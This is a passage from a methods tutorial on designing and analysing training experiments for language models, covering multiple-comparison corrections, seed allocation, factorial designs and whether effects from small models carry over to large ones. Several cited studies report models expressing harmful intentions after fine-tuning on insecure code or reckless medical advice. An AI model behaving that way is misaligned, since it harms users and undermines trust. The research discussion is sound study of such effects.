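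Zhang divided the comparisons into separate families in an audit of 30 failed episodes of the household-task agent. Credit scores were used to choose where in each episode the agent would try a different action. One family contained seven comparisons, with intervals widened to allow for all seven. The new actions raised success by 8.5 points over repeating the original action (interval 0.6 to 20.6). Using the scores instead of choosing at random gained 3.3 points (interval −2.1 to 13.3), which Zhang reports as unresolved. A separate family covered two questions about which information had helped.

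### Four procedures on one set of p-values

Suppose a developer with more compute compares five changes to the labels with one baseline, running each of the six conditions on the same eight seeds, for 48 runs in total. A mixed model that pools all six conditions has 35 degrees of freedom. The results below are invented, and the last three columns give the cut-off that each p-value has to meet for an overall level of 5%.

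| Intervention | t | p | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-corrected labels | 3.09 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Disputed comparisons removed | 2.69 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Raters given reference sources | 2.23 | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Two raters per comparison | 2.16 | 0.038 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Re-collected labels | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

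Without a correction for multiple tests, the first four would count as significant. The Bonferroni method divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.01 for each. Only expert correction passes at that threshold. The method keeps the chance of at least one false positive at or below 5% however the tests are correlated, because that chance can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

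Holm's method gives the same guarantee with more power:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, then 0.05/3, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its cut-off. That test and all later ones are not significant.

Here 0.004 and 0.011 pass, but 0.032 is above 0.0167, so the procedure stops with two significant effects. Holm's method never finds fewer effects than Bonferroni's, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni for the final tests. Bonferroni is still convenient for confidence intervals, and for planning because its cut-off is known in advance.

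The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the effects declared significant. It works from the other end:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and number them from 1 to m.
2. Give p-value number i the cut-off 0.05 × i/m.
3. Find the largest p-value that meets its own cut-off. Declare it and all smaller ones significant.

The fourth p-value, 0.038, is below its cut-off of 0.040, so the first four effects all count, including the third, whose p-value of 0.032 is above its own cut-off of 0.030. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for tests with many kinds of positive correlation. It is weaker than Holm's because it allows more false positives when there are more real effects. Adding interventions that obviously work therefore makes it easier for a doubtful one to pass.

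Dunnett's test compares several conditions with one baseline. It calculates the correlation that the shared baseline produces between the tests, and uses it to set a single cut-off for the largest t value. For five interventions and 35 degrees of freedom, the cut-off is about 2.64, compared with 2.72 under Bonferroni, which allows for any possible correlation. The t values for expert correction and for removing disputed comparisons both exceed 2.64. Dunnett's test limits the chance of any false positive to 5%, but it assumes normal scores and equal variances, and it doesn't cover comparisons between two interventions.

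Holm's method suits a small family of primary comparisons analyzed with paired t-tests or exact tests. Dunnett's test also suits it if the developer is willing to pool the variance. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for screening, where the developer will test the promising interventions again and can tolerate a few false positives.

### The price in seeds

In the running example, testing two interventions and a baseline on the same eight seeds uses all 24 runs. Without correction, each comparison has 92% power to detect a 5-point effect. The Bonferroni correction requires p below 0.025 for each test, which raises the cut-off for t with 7 degrees of freedom from 2.36 to 2.84 and lowers the power of each comparison to 83%.

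Adding a third intervention leaves six seeds per condition. The significance level for each test falls to 0.0167, only 5 degrees of freedom remain, and the critical t-value rises to 3.53. Power is then 53%.

| Interventions | Seeds per condition with 24 runs | Power for each comparison | Total runs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 99% | 14 |
| 2 | 8 | 83% | 24 |
| 3 | 6 | 53% | 36 |
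| 5 | 4 | 15% | 60 |

Most of the extra compute goes to running more conditions. Going from one intervention to five raises the seeds needed per condition only from seven to ten, but the number of conditions rises from two to six.

Pooling the conditions in a mixed model recovers much of the lost power. Two interventions on eight seeds give 14 degrees of freedom, so Dunnett's cut-off is 2.46 and power returns to 92%. With three interventions on six seeds, power reaches about 78%. Nearly all of this gain comes from the better variance estimate and very little from Dunnett's allowance for correlation, so the developer should decide whether to pool before seeing which analysis gives the better result.

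The two-test family also leaves out the comparison between expert-corrected and re-collected labels, which shows whether expertise mattered. Adding it makes three tests on the same 24 runs and lowers the power under Bonferroni correction to 77%.

Testing in a fixed order avoids this. The developer first compares expert-corrected with original labels at the full 5% level, and compares expert-corrected with re-collected labels, again at 5%, only if the first result is significant. The chance of any false positive stays at 5% because the second test counts only if the first is significant. Each test has 92% power for a 5-point effect, so if both effects are that large, the chance of detecting both is at least 84%. If the first result isn't significant, though, the developer can't claim anything from the second test, however small its p-value.

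### The floor on exact p-values

Multiple-comparison corrections are especially restrictive for the exact sign-flip test, whose two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/2ⁿ with n paired seeds. The table gives the largest number of comparisons for which that smallest possible p-value still passes a Bonferroni correction at 5%.

| Paired seeds | Smallest p-value | Largest family |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0625 | None |
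| 6 | 0.031 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 25 |

Eight seeds can be barely enough for six comparisons, the design that Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) planned in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*. They trained language agents that search for evidence before answering questions. To measure how much one decision contributed, they returned the agent to that point, ran both the action it had chosen and an alternative, and used the same frozen model to finish each attempt. They used the difference in final scores as part of the training signal.

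One study's primary family of tests contained six comparisons on eight paired seeds. Four compared full training runs of the new method with each of two baselines on each of two question sets. The gains ranged from 3.9 to 5.8 points, and all eight seeds favoured the new method in all four comparisons, so each p-value was 2/256, or 0.0078. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by six, which gives 0.047. The other two comparisons tested a single training update, and their gains of 0.1 and 0.4 points weren't significant.

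A seventh comparison in the family would have raised the adjusted value to 0.055, and all four main results would have lost significance. Leaving out the two single-update comparisons would have lowered it to 0.031. The evidence about the four results would have been the same either way, which is why a family chosen after seeing the results isn't credible. The p-values are also identical even though the effect sizes differ, so the confidence intervals Meng and colleagues report are more informative. The smallest of the four gains has an interval from 2.6 to 5.1 points.

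A paired t-test has no such floor, but with eight seeds its very small p-values depend heavily on the assumption of normal scores.

### The random-reward study

*Probe with Participation Trophies* is an example of these choices with more seeds and many more tests. It trained language models by reinforcement learning with rewards decided by coin flips, to see whether they could improve at arithmetic without feedback on which answers were right. Results varied widely between seeds, with some runs improving enormously and others collapsing.

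One experiment trained the same 7B checkpoint on five kinds of prompt, with 32 shared seeds for three of them and 16 for the other two. The clearest comparison was between prompts of random text fragments with and without an instruction to solve a maths problem. The mean absolute change in accuracy was 12.6 points with the instruction and 1.1 points without it. Accuracy changed more with the instruction for all 32 seeds, which gives the smallest possible p-value for 32 pairs, 2/2³². That is about 5 in 10 billion, small enough to remain significant after almost any correction for multiple comparisons.

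Even 32 seeds were too few to show whether the instruction made improvement more likely. Four runs with the instruction gained more than 10 points, and none without it did (p = 0.125 before any correction). The average score fell slightly in both conditions.

The study divided 290 exploratory tests into seven families, such as comparisons between prompts and comparisons between stages of pre-training, and applied Holm's method within each. It also reports a correction across all 290. The choice of method mattered for a family of 12 tests on how models develop during pre-training. After random-reward training on eight shared seeds, checkpoints from the later stage scored 17.3 points higher than earlier ones, with a higher score on every seed. Holm's method raised the p-value from 0.0078 to 0.094, so none of the 12 results remained significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, applied to the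 same published p-values, would have left five significant.

Comparisons with fewer seeds could not reach statistical significance. One pair of checkpoints differed by 25.9 points when the rewards were correct, but with four seeds the p-value couldn't go below 0.125. The study states that these families of comparisons were chosen after the results were known, and that the corrections don't account for earlier choices. Those choices included the training settings, which were selected partly using a sweep of 1,224 runs.

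A separate experiment did have its tests planned in advance. It trained a checkpoint from the end of pre-training and a slightly later one with the same responses, random rewards and initial adapter weights. Both could train on the same responses because a frozen model had written them all beforehand. The runs came in 16 sets of four, with one run in each set for each combination of learner and source of responses. All 64 runs together took about 17 GPU-hours.

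Only one of the six planned tests remained significant after Holm's correction. In that test, both checkpoints were trained on the earlier one's responses. The later checkpoint's accuracy changed more than the earlier one's in 13 sets, less in two and equally in one (p = 0.0074 before correction and 0.044 after).

The developer could share responses between conditions in the same way, which would probably increase ρ. But this would remove the part of the labels' effect that comes through changes in the assistant's own responses.

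### How many runs the baseline should get

Every comparison uses the baseline, so it may seem natural to give it more runs. Suppose k interventions have n runs each, the baseline has n₀, and no seeds are shared. Each comparison has variance

σ²(1/n₀ + 1/n)

and the total number of runs is n₀ + kn. Moving one run from every intervention to the baseline frees k runs. It raises 1/n by about 1/n² and lowers 1/n₀ by about k/n₀². At the best allocation these changes balance, so

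k/n₀² = 1/n², which gives n₀ = n√k

*Adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial* credits this result to Dunnett. According to *Design Considerations for a Phase II Platform Trial in Major Depressive Disorder*, the rule minimises the standard error when outcomes are normal and variances are equal, but other ratios may be better if treatments are added or dropped during the trial. Other ratios may also be better when a developer adds an intervention halfway through a retraining experiment.

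With 24 runs and two interventions, the rule gives about ten baseline runs and seven for each intervention. The variance of each intervention's estimated effect is only 3% lower than with eight runs per group. The reduction grows to 13% with five interventions and 20% with nine.

The rule doesn't carry over directly to paired seeds. An extra baseline run on a new seed has no partner in the other conditions, and repeating the baseline on an old seed mostly reproduces the same result. A mixed model can still use the unpaired runs. If the variances are known and n seeds have every condition, the variance of a comparison is

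σ²[(1 − ρ²)/n + (1 − ρ)²/n₀]

With ρ at 0.6, changing the developer's plan from 8, 8 and 8 runs to 10, 7 and 7 raises this variance by 7%. Minimising it for a fixed total shows that baseline-only runs help only when

k > (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

For ρ = 0.6 the right-hand side is 4, so extra baseline runs would be worthwhile only with at least five interventions. With two interventions, every condition should run on every seed.

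### Factorial designs

So far each run has tested one intervention or the baseline. In a factorial design the developer combines the interventions, so every run contributes to several comparisons. Suppose the developer also wants to test adding examples of polite disagreement to the training data. A 2 by 2 design has four conditions, and running each with the same six seeds uses the 24 runs. The averages below are invented.

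| | Original labels | Expert-corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Without added examples | 30% | 25% |
| With added examples | 26% | 23% |

The main effect of a change is its effect averaged over both settings of the other change. For the labels this is ½[(25 − 30) + (23 − 26)], or −4 points. For the added examples it is ½[(26 − 30) + (23 − 25)], or −3 points. The interaction measures how far the effect of one change depends on the other:

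(23 − 26) − (25 − 30) = +2 points

Together the changes lower the endorsement rate by 7 points, 2 fewer than the sum of their separate effects.

Each main effect is estimated from all 24 runs, 12 with the intervention and 12 without. If ρ is 0.6 for every pair of conditions, a main effect has a standard error of 1.03 points, the same as if the developer had spent the whole budget testing that one intervention. In the three-condition design with eight seeds, each comparison has a standard error of 1.26 points. After correcting for two main effects, the power to detect a 5-point effect is 90%, compared with 83% in the three-condition design.

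The interaction is much harder to detect than a main effect because it is a difference between two differences. Its standard error is 2.07 points, twice that of a main effect, so estimating it as precisely would take four times as many runs, or 96. An experiment with 24 runs would detect a 5-point interaction only about half the time, before any correction, and real interactions are often smaller.

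The main effect averages over a recipe the developer may never use. In the invented table, expert correction lowers the rate by 5 points in the current recipe, but its main effect is 4 points. If the developer cares only about the current recipe, the 5-point figure is the right one, and it has a standard error of 1.46 points because it uses only half the runs. A factorial design is most useful when the developer would consider adopting either change and expects each to work about as well with the other as without it. A two-by-two design can't separate original, re-collected and expert-corrected labels, which are three versions of one factor. Crossing all three with the added examples would make six conditions, with four seeds each.

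*Probe with Participation Trophies* included a 2 by 2 experiment with shared responses, which showed a large interaction. The later checkpoint gained 3.9 points more than the earlier one when both learned from the earlier checkpoint's responses, and 10.7 points more when both learned from the later checkpoint's. The learner's main effect is the average of these differences, 7.3 points, and the interaction is the gap between them, 6.8 points. The interaction had the same sign in 13 of 16 sets (p = 0.021), but it wasn't among the planned tests.

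Each added two-level factor doubles the number of combinations. Chavarro Polania (2026), in *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining*, tested five settings for training small language models from scratch: depth, width, learning rate, batch size and how early the learning rate starts to fall. A full design would have had 32 conditions. The study's main screen used 16, chosen so that each main effect is aliased (mixed up) only with the interaction of the other four factors, which is usually negligible. Each two-factor interaction is aliased with a three-factor one, so the screen can't identify interactions cleanly.

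Each condition ran for five and for ten minutes, with five seeds at each length, so each main effect was a comparison of 40 runs with 40 others. Changing one setting at a time from a common baseline, with the 80 runs divided equally, would have left only about 13 runs in each group and tripled the variance of each estimate.

Chavarro Polania applied the Benjamini–Hochberg method to the five main effects at each training length. Four were significant at both lengths. The fifth, the timing of the learning-rate decay, had no clear effect, although an earlier two-minute pilot with one run per condition had suggested one. Holm's method would have kept the same four effects, but with a Bonferroni correction the effect of the learning rate, whose uncorrected p-values were 0.023 and 0.022, would not have been significant.

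A follow-up examined interactions with the batch size fixed. The paper describes them as smaller than the main effects, which is true of the largest ones, but depth and width still interacted substantially. After ten minutes, deeper models had a loss 0.0133 bits per byte higher than shallower models when both were wide, but only 0.0035 higher when both were narrow. The follow-up repeated runs on a fixed seed, so its intervals understate the uncertainty.

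Screens like this are practical when a run takes ten minutes. For the developer's 8B assistant, 16 conditions with five seeds each would take 80 runs, more than three times the budget.

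## Dividing compute between seeds, evaluation and model size

The budget of 24 runs counts only training compute, and every run trains the full 8B assistant. Grading answers also uses compute, which leaves less for training runs. The developer could do many more runs with a smaller model.

### How many prompts to use per run

Suppose a run costs C to train, and each answer costs c to generate and grade. With N prompts per run, a budget B pays for B/(C + cN) runs. Let v be the variance between runs and w the variance that the noise in a single answer adds. The average over all the runs then has variance

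(v + w/N) × (C + cN) / B

A larger N shrinks the noise from the test but leaves compute for fewer runs. The terms that depend on N are vcN, which grows, and wC/N, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

N = √[(C/c) × (w/v)]

The best test is therefore longer when runs are expensive or answers are noisy, and shorter when runs differ a lot.

In the invented example, two runs of one recipe disagreed on 24% of prompts, so w is 1,200 squared points. For a comparison on shared seeds, v is the part of the seed variance that pairing doesn't cancel, which is 6.4. If a run takes as much compute as 20,000 answers, the formula gives √(20,000 × 1,200/6.4), or about 1,900 prompts, close to the 2,000 the developer planned. With independent seeds, v would be 16 and the best number of prompts would be about 1,200.

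| Prompts per run | Runs the same budget buys | Variance relative to the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26 | 2.4 |
| 500 | 26 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 1.04 |
| 2,000 | 24 | 1.00 |
| 4,000 | 22 | 1.04 |
| 10,000 | 18 | 1.27 |
| 50,000 | 8 | 2.9 |

Any number between 1,000 and 4,000 is within 5% of the best, so rough guesses of the costs are good enough.

The compute needed for training runs and test answers differs enormously between projects. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes adapter fine-tuning runs that take 20 to 75 minutes on one GPU, followed by a test with 960 answers per model. If such a test took 10 minutes, a 20-minute run would use as much compute as 1,920 answers, and with the developer's variances the best test would have only 600 prompts. By contrast, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) describes training 32B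 models to write code, where a single run took up to 44 hours on 256 GPUs. Testing takes a tiny fraction of that compute, so the test should be as long as the supply of good problems allows.

A longer test soon stops helping, though. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) compared pre-training runs with different seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.00270 in their loss on held-out text. Removing the noise caused by the limited amount of test text left 0.00267, so even an infinitely long test would have reduced the spread by only about 1%.

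Teams with few prompts often sample several answers to each. The 960 answers in the adapter study came from 240 prompts with four answers each. Repeated answers reduce the noise from sampling but not the noise from the choice of prompts, so a new prompt always helps at least as much as another answer to an old one. Repeats make sense when good prompts are hard to write.

The formula covers only the prompts on the test. If the result has to generalise to new prompts, the best number of prompts rises from 1,900 to about 3,000, given the 20-point variation in the effect between prompts assumed earlier. Alternatively, each seed could have its own set of 2,000 prompts, shared by its three runs. Variation from the choice of prompts would then also average out over seeds, but the developer would have to write 16,000 prompts.

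### The error from using a smaller model

The compute needed to fine-tune a model on a fixed dataset is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so a run with a 1-billion-parameter (1B) model needs about an eighth as much as an 8B run. For three conditions, the developer's budget covers either eight paired seeds at 8B or about 64 at 1B.

The 1B runs estimate the effect of the labels in a 1B model, which may differ from the effect in the 8B assistant. The difference between the two effects is the transfer error. If the small experiment has n paired seeds, its expected squared error as an estimate of the 8B effect is

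σ_D²/n + (transfer error)²

More seeds shrink only the first term.

With σ at 4 points and ρ at 0.6 for both sizes, σ_D² is 12.8. The 8B experiment has an expected squared error of 12.8/8 = 1.6 and no transfer error. The 1B experiment has an expected squared error of 12.8/64 = 0.2 plus the squared transfer error. The 1B experiment therefore gives the better estimate only if the transfer error is below √1.4, or about 1.2 points. For example, if correction lowers the 8B endorsement rate by 5 points, it would have to lower the 1B rate by between 3.8 and 6.2 points for the 1B estimate to be better.

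The threshold depends on the assumptions as follows.

| Change to the assumptions | Squared error at 8B | Squared error from seeds at 1B | Largest acceptable transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 points |
| σ is 6 points at 1B | 1.6 | 0.45 | 1.1 points |
| 1B runs are free and unlimited | 1.6 | 0 | 1.3 points |
| ρ is 0 at both sizes | 4.0 | 0.5 | 1.9 points |
| σ is 8 points at both sizes | 6.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 points |
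| Budget of 6 runs at 8B | 6.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 points |
| Budget of 96 runs at 8B | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.6 points |

The choice between a small and a large model depends on how noisy the large experiment would be. A developer who can run only two seeds per condition at 8B has much more reason to use a small model than one who can run 32. Reducing the compute needed for each small run hardly matters, because the seed error at 1B is already small.

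The 1B experiment would also look more precise about the 8B effect than it is. Its 95% interval extends only 0.9 points either side of the estimate, but that reflects only uncertainty about the effect in 1B models. If transfer errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, such an interval would contain the 8B effect only about 23% of the time.

Small models are the better choice when the developer only needs to know the direction of the effect. An experiment with 64 seeds at 1B has 80% power to detect a 1.3-point effect, while one with eight seeds at 8B has the same power only when the effect is 4.1 points. A transfer error of 3 points doesn't change the conclusion about direction, as long as the effect has the same sign at both sizes and is large enough to detect at 1B.

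No number of 1B runs can measure the transfer error. A team could estimate its typical magnitude from earlier interventions tested at both model sizes, by averaging the squared gaps between the two estimates and subtracting the seed variance of each. Without such earlier tests, the team has to rely on other people's experiments.

### Whether larger models vary less between seeds

Some evidence suggests that larger models are more consistent, in which case σ would be higher at 1B. Zheng and colleagues ran three versions of their code training with three seeds each at 7B and 32B. The share of problems solved had a standard deviation of about 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7B and no more than about 0.5 at 32B. But the two models come from different families, so size may not be the reason. The spread at 32B also depended on the outcome measured. On hard problems, the share of programs that failed because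 they were wrong, not just slow, had a standard deviation of 3.3 points in one condition.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word predictions of pre-trained models that differed only in seed. Late in training, the larger models' predictions grew more alike across seeds, while the smaller models' never did. However, closer agreement on individual words does not necessarily mean a smaller σ for a behaviour such as endorsing false claims.

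Other results suggest the opposite. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* reports a standard deviation for DPO of 0.61 points at 1.5B (three seeds) and 2.01 at 3B (only two seeds), but a separate five-seed experiment with DPO at 1.5B gave 2.27. The paper also lists standard deviations of zero at 7B, but only because a bug kept the seed from reaching the code that orders the data. The 4.4 points that Kirouane and Petrocheilos found came from a 35B model.

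The developer therefore can't assume that σ is the same at both sizes, or that it falls with size. Eight baseline runs at 1B use as much compute as one at 8B, so the developer can easily measure σ for the small model directly.

### How well pre-training results carry over

Most research on transfer between sizes is about choosing pre-training data. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models on 25 text collections at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that gave better small models also gave better 1B models. At 150 million parameters, it did for about 80% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

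Some of those errors must be noise, since 1B runs of the same recipe had standard deviations of up to 2 points. Others are real crossovers, where one collection is better for small models and another for large ones. Fitting a trend through several small sizes could predict a crossover, but none of the eight methods that Magnusson and colleagues tried was more accurate for the same compute than ranking the collections at a single size.

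On two programming tests, small models solved so few problems that their scores predicted almost nothing. Measuring the probability the models gave to the correct answer, rather than whether they solved the problem, raised the accuracy of the choices to about 80%. This change didn't help on two mathematics tests.

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) found a similar pattern with ten training datasets. The losses of 57-million-parameter models generally correlated strongly with those of 760-million-parameter models that used 175 times as much compute. This held even on some tests where the small models answered no better than chance. The correlation was weaker on two of six tests, especially for the smallest models.

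There also seems to be a minimum useful model size. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) ranked mixtures of training data using models of various sizes. Rankings from models with at least 15 million parameters correlated above 0.89 with rankings from 1-billion-parameter models, while those from 1-million-parameter models correlated at only 0.73.

The small model's learning rate also matters. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), the correlation between small and large models' dataset rankings was below 0.75 when the small models were trained at standard learning rates. Lowering those rates raised the correlation above 0.92.

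All these figures describe rankings, and even a perfect ranking can come with a large transfer error. If every label correction had half as much effect at 1B as at 8B, experiments at 1B would rank the corrections correctly but estimate a 5-point effect at 8B as 2.5 points.

*Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) found both patterns when it trained models with 25 million and about 1 billion parameters on two kinds of data about cause and effect. One kind led the models to get the direction of an effect backwards more often, and this difference persisted at the larger size. But the measured effects shrank by a factor of 4.4 with one kind of data and 2.3 with the other. The individual mistakes didn't carry over, since the large model repeated only six of the small model's 17, about as many as chance would produce. A developer who used a 1B model to find which false claims cause trouble could easily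 pick the wrong ones.

### How well post-training effects carry over

The developer's experiment changes post-training, where the evidence is thinner and less encouraging. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* compared training methods on school mathematics problems at four model sizes. SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't refer back to the starting model, lowered a 3B model's score by 3.8 points, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 7.7. At 7B, SimPO raised the score by 10.0 points, the most of any method, and supervised fine-tuning raised it by only 0.6.

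Formatting may explain much of this reversal. The main score counts an answer only if it is in the required format, and the untrained 3B model scored 10.7% on that measure but 62.9% when any format counted. At 7B, the published gaps between the strict and lenient scores imply lenient scores of about 81% for SimPO and 80% for supervised fine-tuning. Using the small model to choose a method would still have led to a bad choice for the strict score, but results on a different outcome measure might have carried over better to the larger model.

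*Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports much better transfer for a different decision, how to divide a fixed labelling budget between supervised examples and preference or reinforcement learning. The experiments used three model families of up to 14B parameters. The best split for a small model was not reliably the best for a larger one. But a split from the middle of the range that worked well in the small model came within 5% of the larger model's best score in 94.3% of cases, and within 10% in 97.1%.

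Those success rates are less impressive than they look because many splits count as successes. In most tasks, between 55% and 75% of the range of possible splits scored within 10% of the best, so a random choice would often succeed too. On a test where the best score is 80%, a 5% tolerance allows a loss of 4 points, nearly as large as the effect the developer is trying to measure. The training data also closely matched each test, and Wang and colleagues expect transfer to be less reliable when it doesn't.

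Some behaviours barely appear in small models. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it express harmful intentions in reply to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters. They trained each on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code, with two seeds, and scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 10.

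Only two models were clearly less aligned after training on insecure code with both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. The gap was 3.1 and 4.4 points for the largest model, and 1.0 and 1.2 for the other. Three more models showed a significant gap with one seed but not the other. The smallest models showed almost no gap, and one 20B model was about a point better aligned after the insecure code. Researchers who tested only small models would have concluded that insecure code is harmless.

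When Schreiber and Goldstein instead trained the models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and the effect grew with model size (a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.67 for code). Small models would have shown the right direction of the effect but understated its strength. So the training data can determine whether a small model is good enough, even when the behaviour and the test stay the same. The large models also come from different families than many of the small ones, so size isn't the only difference between them.

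Interventions meant to prevent misbehaviour can also have different effects at different model sizes. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues first taught a model that unsafe behaviour belongs in a specially marked context, then trained it on unsafe examples in that context. This reduced misalignment on unrelated tests by about 20 points in a 120B model. The benefit did not carry over reliably to 30B and 550B models from the same family, which suggests that the training settings need tuning for each size. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a change to the pre-training data made both 1.7B and 3B models more resistant to attempts to bypass their safety training, but shifted the value priorities of only the 3B model.

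Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured how the compute needed to correct a behaviour grows with model size, using models from 0.5B to 72B. With compute modelled as growing as N^α, where N is the number of parameters, the estimates of α were −0.05 for false answers, 0.48 for risky stated attitudes and 0.89 for sycophancy, the developer's concern. The sycophancy estimate is too uncertain to show whether α is above or below 1. If it is correct, an 8B model needs about 6.4 times as much compute as a 1B model. Each training example takes about eight times as much compute at 8B, so the two models would need a similar number of examples, which would make it easier to apply results from the smaller model to the larger one.

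Canale also proves that trends fitted to small models can mislead even when the data are perfect. If the effort is a sum of several power laws, the fastest-growing one makes up more of the total as models get larger, so a fit to small models underestimates how steeply the effort grows in larger ones. The measured exponent did rise at the larger sizes for false answers and risky attitudes.

In several of these studies, effects changed by a factor of two or more, or changed sign, though the studies don't give a typical transfer error for label correction. For a 5-point effect, the transfer error in the 1B experiment must be below 1.2 points, or 24% of the effect. The developer wants to know how large the effect is in the 8B assistant and has only two interventions to test, so the 24 runs should stay at 8B.

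### Screening small and confirming large

Small runs are better for studying how a behaviour arises. For example, the developer might want to know whether sycophancy grows steadily with the share of wrong labels, or whether a few very persuasive answers cause most of it. Such questions need many conditions, which fit within the compute budget at 1B but not at 8B. The size of the effect may be different in the 8B assistant, but the 1B results can suggest which change to the labels is worth testing there.

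The small model must be able to show the behaviour being studied. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), mathematical reasoning appeared only in models with at least 546 million parameters, and the effects of most interventions grew with size. A 1B model that can't tell true claims about tax law from false ones can't learn to reject only the false ones, however the training data is labelled. The developer can check for this by testing a few baseline runs. If the model endorses true and false claims equally often, the developer needs a larger model, even if that means only a few runs.

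When there are many candidates, the developer can screen them at 1B and confirm the best one at 8B. In the earlier case of five changes to the labels, with 24 runs at 8B, each comparison with the baseline has only 15% power to detect a 5-point effect, or about 50% if the developer pools the conditions.

The alternative uses the same budget in two steps:

1. Run all six conditions on 12 shared seeds at 1B. These 72 runs cost as much as nine at 8B.
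2. Run the most promising change and the baseline on seven new shared seeds at 8B. These 14 runs bring the total cost to 23.

The second step has 87% power to detect a 5-point effect. It needs no correction for the five candidates because it is a single test on new data. The risk is that the first step picks the wrong candidate. Suppose one change lowers the 8B rate by 5 points, the other four have no effect, and the transfer errors are independent and normal.

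| Standard deviation of the transfer errors | Chance that screening picks the right change | Chance of picking and confirming it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | Nearly 100% | 87% |
| 2 points | 86% | 75% |
| 4 points | 57% | 49% |

Screening therefore tolerates much larger transfer errors than estimation does. It loses its advantage over a pooled test of all five changes at 8B only when the transfer error reaches about 4 points. But it does badly if a change works only in large models, because the first step will usually discard it. The developer could reserve a place in the second step for a well-motivated change that did poorly at 1B, but that would require more runs and a correction for two tests.

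For screening, the probability of agreeing with a false claim may be a better outcome than the endorsement rate, just as probabilities were a better outcome for the programming tests in *DataDecide*. The confirmation at 8B should still use the endorsement rate.

Some studies confirm their results with a single run of a larger model. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained deliberately misaligned models with five seeds at sizes from 7B to 20B, but with one seed at 70B because of the cost. One pair of runs is weak confirmation. In the developer's example, a pair at 8B would show a drop about 92% of the time if the true drop were 5 points, but also 50% of the time if there were no effect. The paper's 70B models also trained at a lower learning rate and mostly for more passes through the data, so a difference between sizes could come from these settings.

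The best learning rate for a 1B model may not suit an 8B model, so the training settings often have to change with model size. The developer should tune them on the baseline at each size, then use the same settings for every condition at that size. Tuning each condition separately would mix the effect of the labels with the effect of the tuning.

The developer could also combine the estimates from both sizes, weighting each by the inverse of its expected squared error. With a typical transfer error of 2 points, seven seeds at 8B and eight at 1B would give an expected squared error of 1.4, compared with 1.6 for eight seeds at 8B alone. The gain is small and depends on a transfer error that the developer has to assume, so reporting the two estimates separately is usually better.

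### Cheaper runs at full size

A team can reduce the compute each full-size run needs instead of shrinking the model, most commonly by training an adapter rather than all the weights. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* compared adapter and full training at 3B. Supervised fine-tuning scored 18.4% with full training and 18.0% with an adapter, DPO scored 14.4% and 16.0%, and SimPO scored 6.9% with both. The methods ranked in the same order both ways, although most of these figures come from single runs. The developer's recipe already uses adapters, but a team that plans to release a model with all its weights trained would have to count the difference between adapter and full training as another kind of transfer error.

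Shorter training is riskier because some effects appear late. Schreiber and Goldstein trained for about 40 steps and tested the models along the way. In the seven cases where insecure code caused misalignment, the last checkpoint without a significant effect came between steps 8 and 36, when the models had already learned at least 75% of the coding task. A team that looked only at progress on the task would have thought training was nearly complete at that point. Stopping every run at step 20 would probably have missed the effect in four of the seven cases.

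If halving the length of training halves the compute per run, the developer can train 16 seeds per condition instead of eight, which lowers the standard error by a factor of √2. Power improves only if the effect keeps more than about 71% of its size, or about 3.5 of the 5 points. The developer can estimate how much of the effect survives by scoring checkpoints from a few full-length runs, though these won't exactly match runs planned to be short, which would lower their learning rate sooner.

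Using fewer comparisons has a similar drawback. Each run includes fewer corrected labels, so the effect will probably shrink. Smaller draws from the pool will also differ more from one another, which may raise σ. The result then applies to assistants trained on the smaller dataset, and the developer would still have to show that the labels matter as much with the full dataset.

*Train Once, Answer All* saves compute by combining several experiments in one pre-training run. For example, one adds test questions to the training text, and another adds invented facts. This works when each change affects a different outcome and the changes don't interfere with each other. The developer's three sets of labels all affect the endorsement rate, so each set needs its own runs.

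## Running the seeds in stages and reading the result

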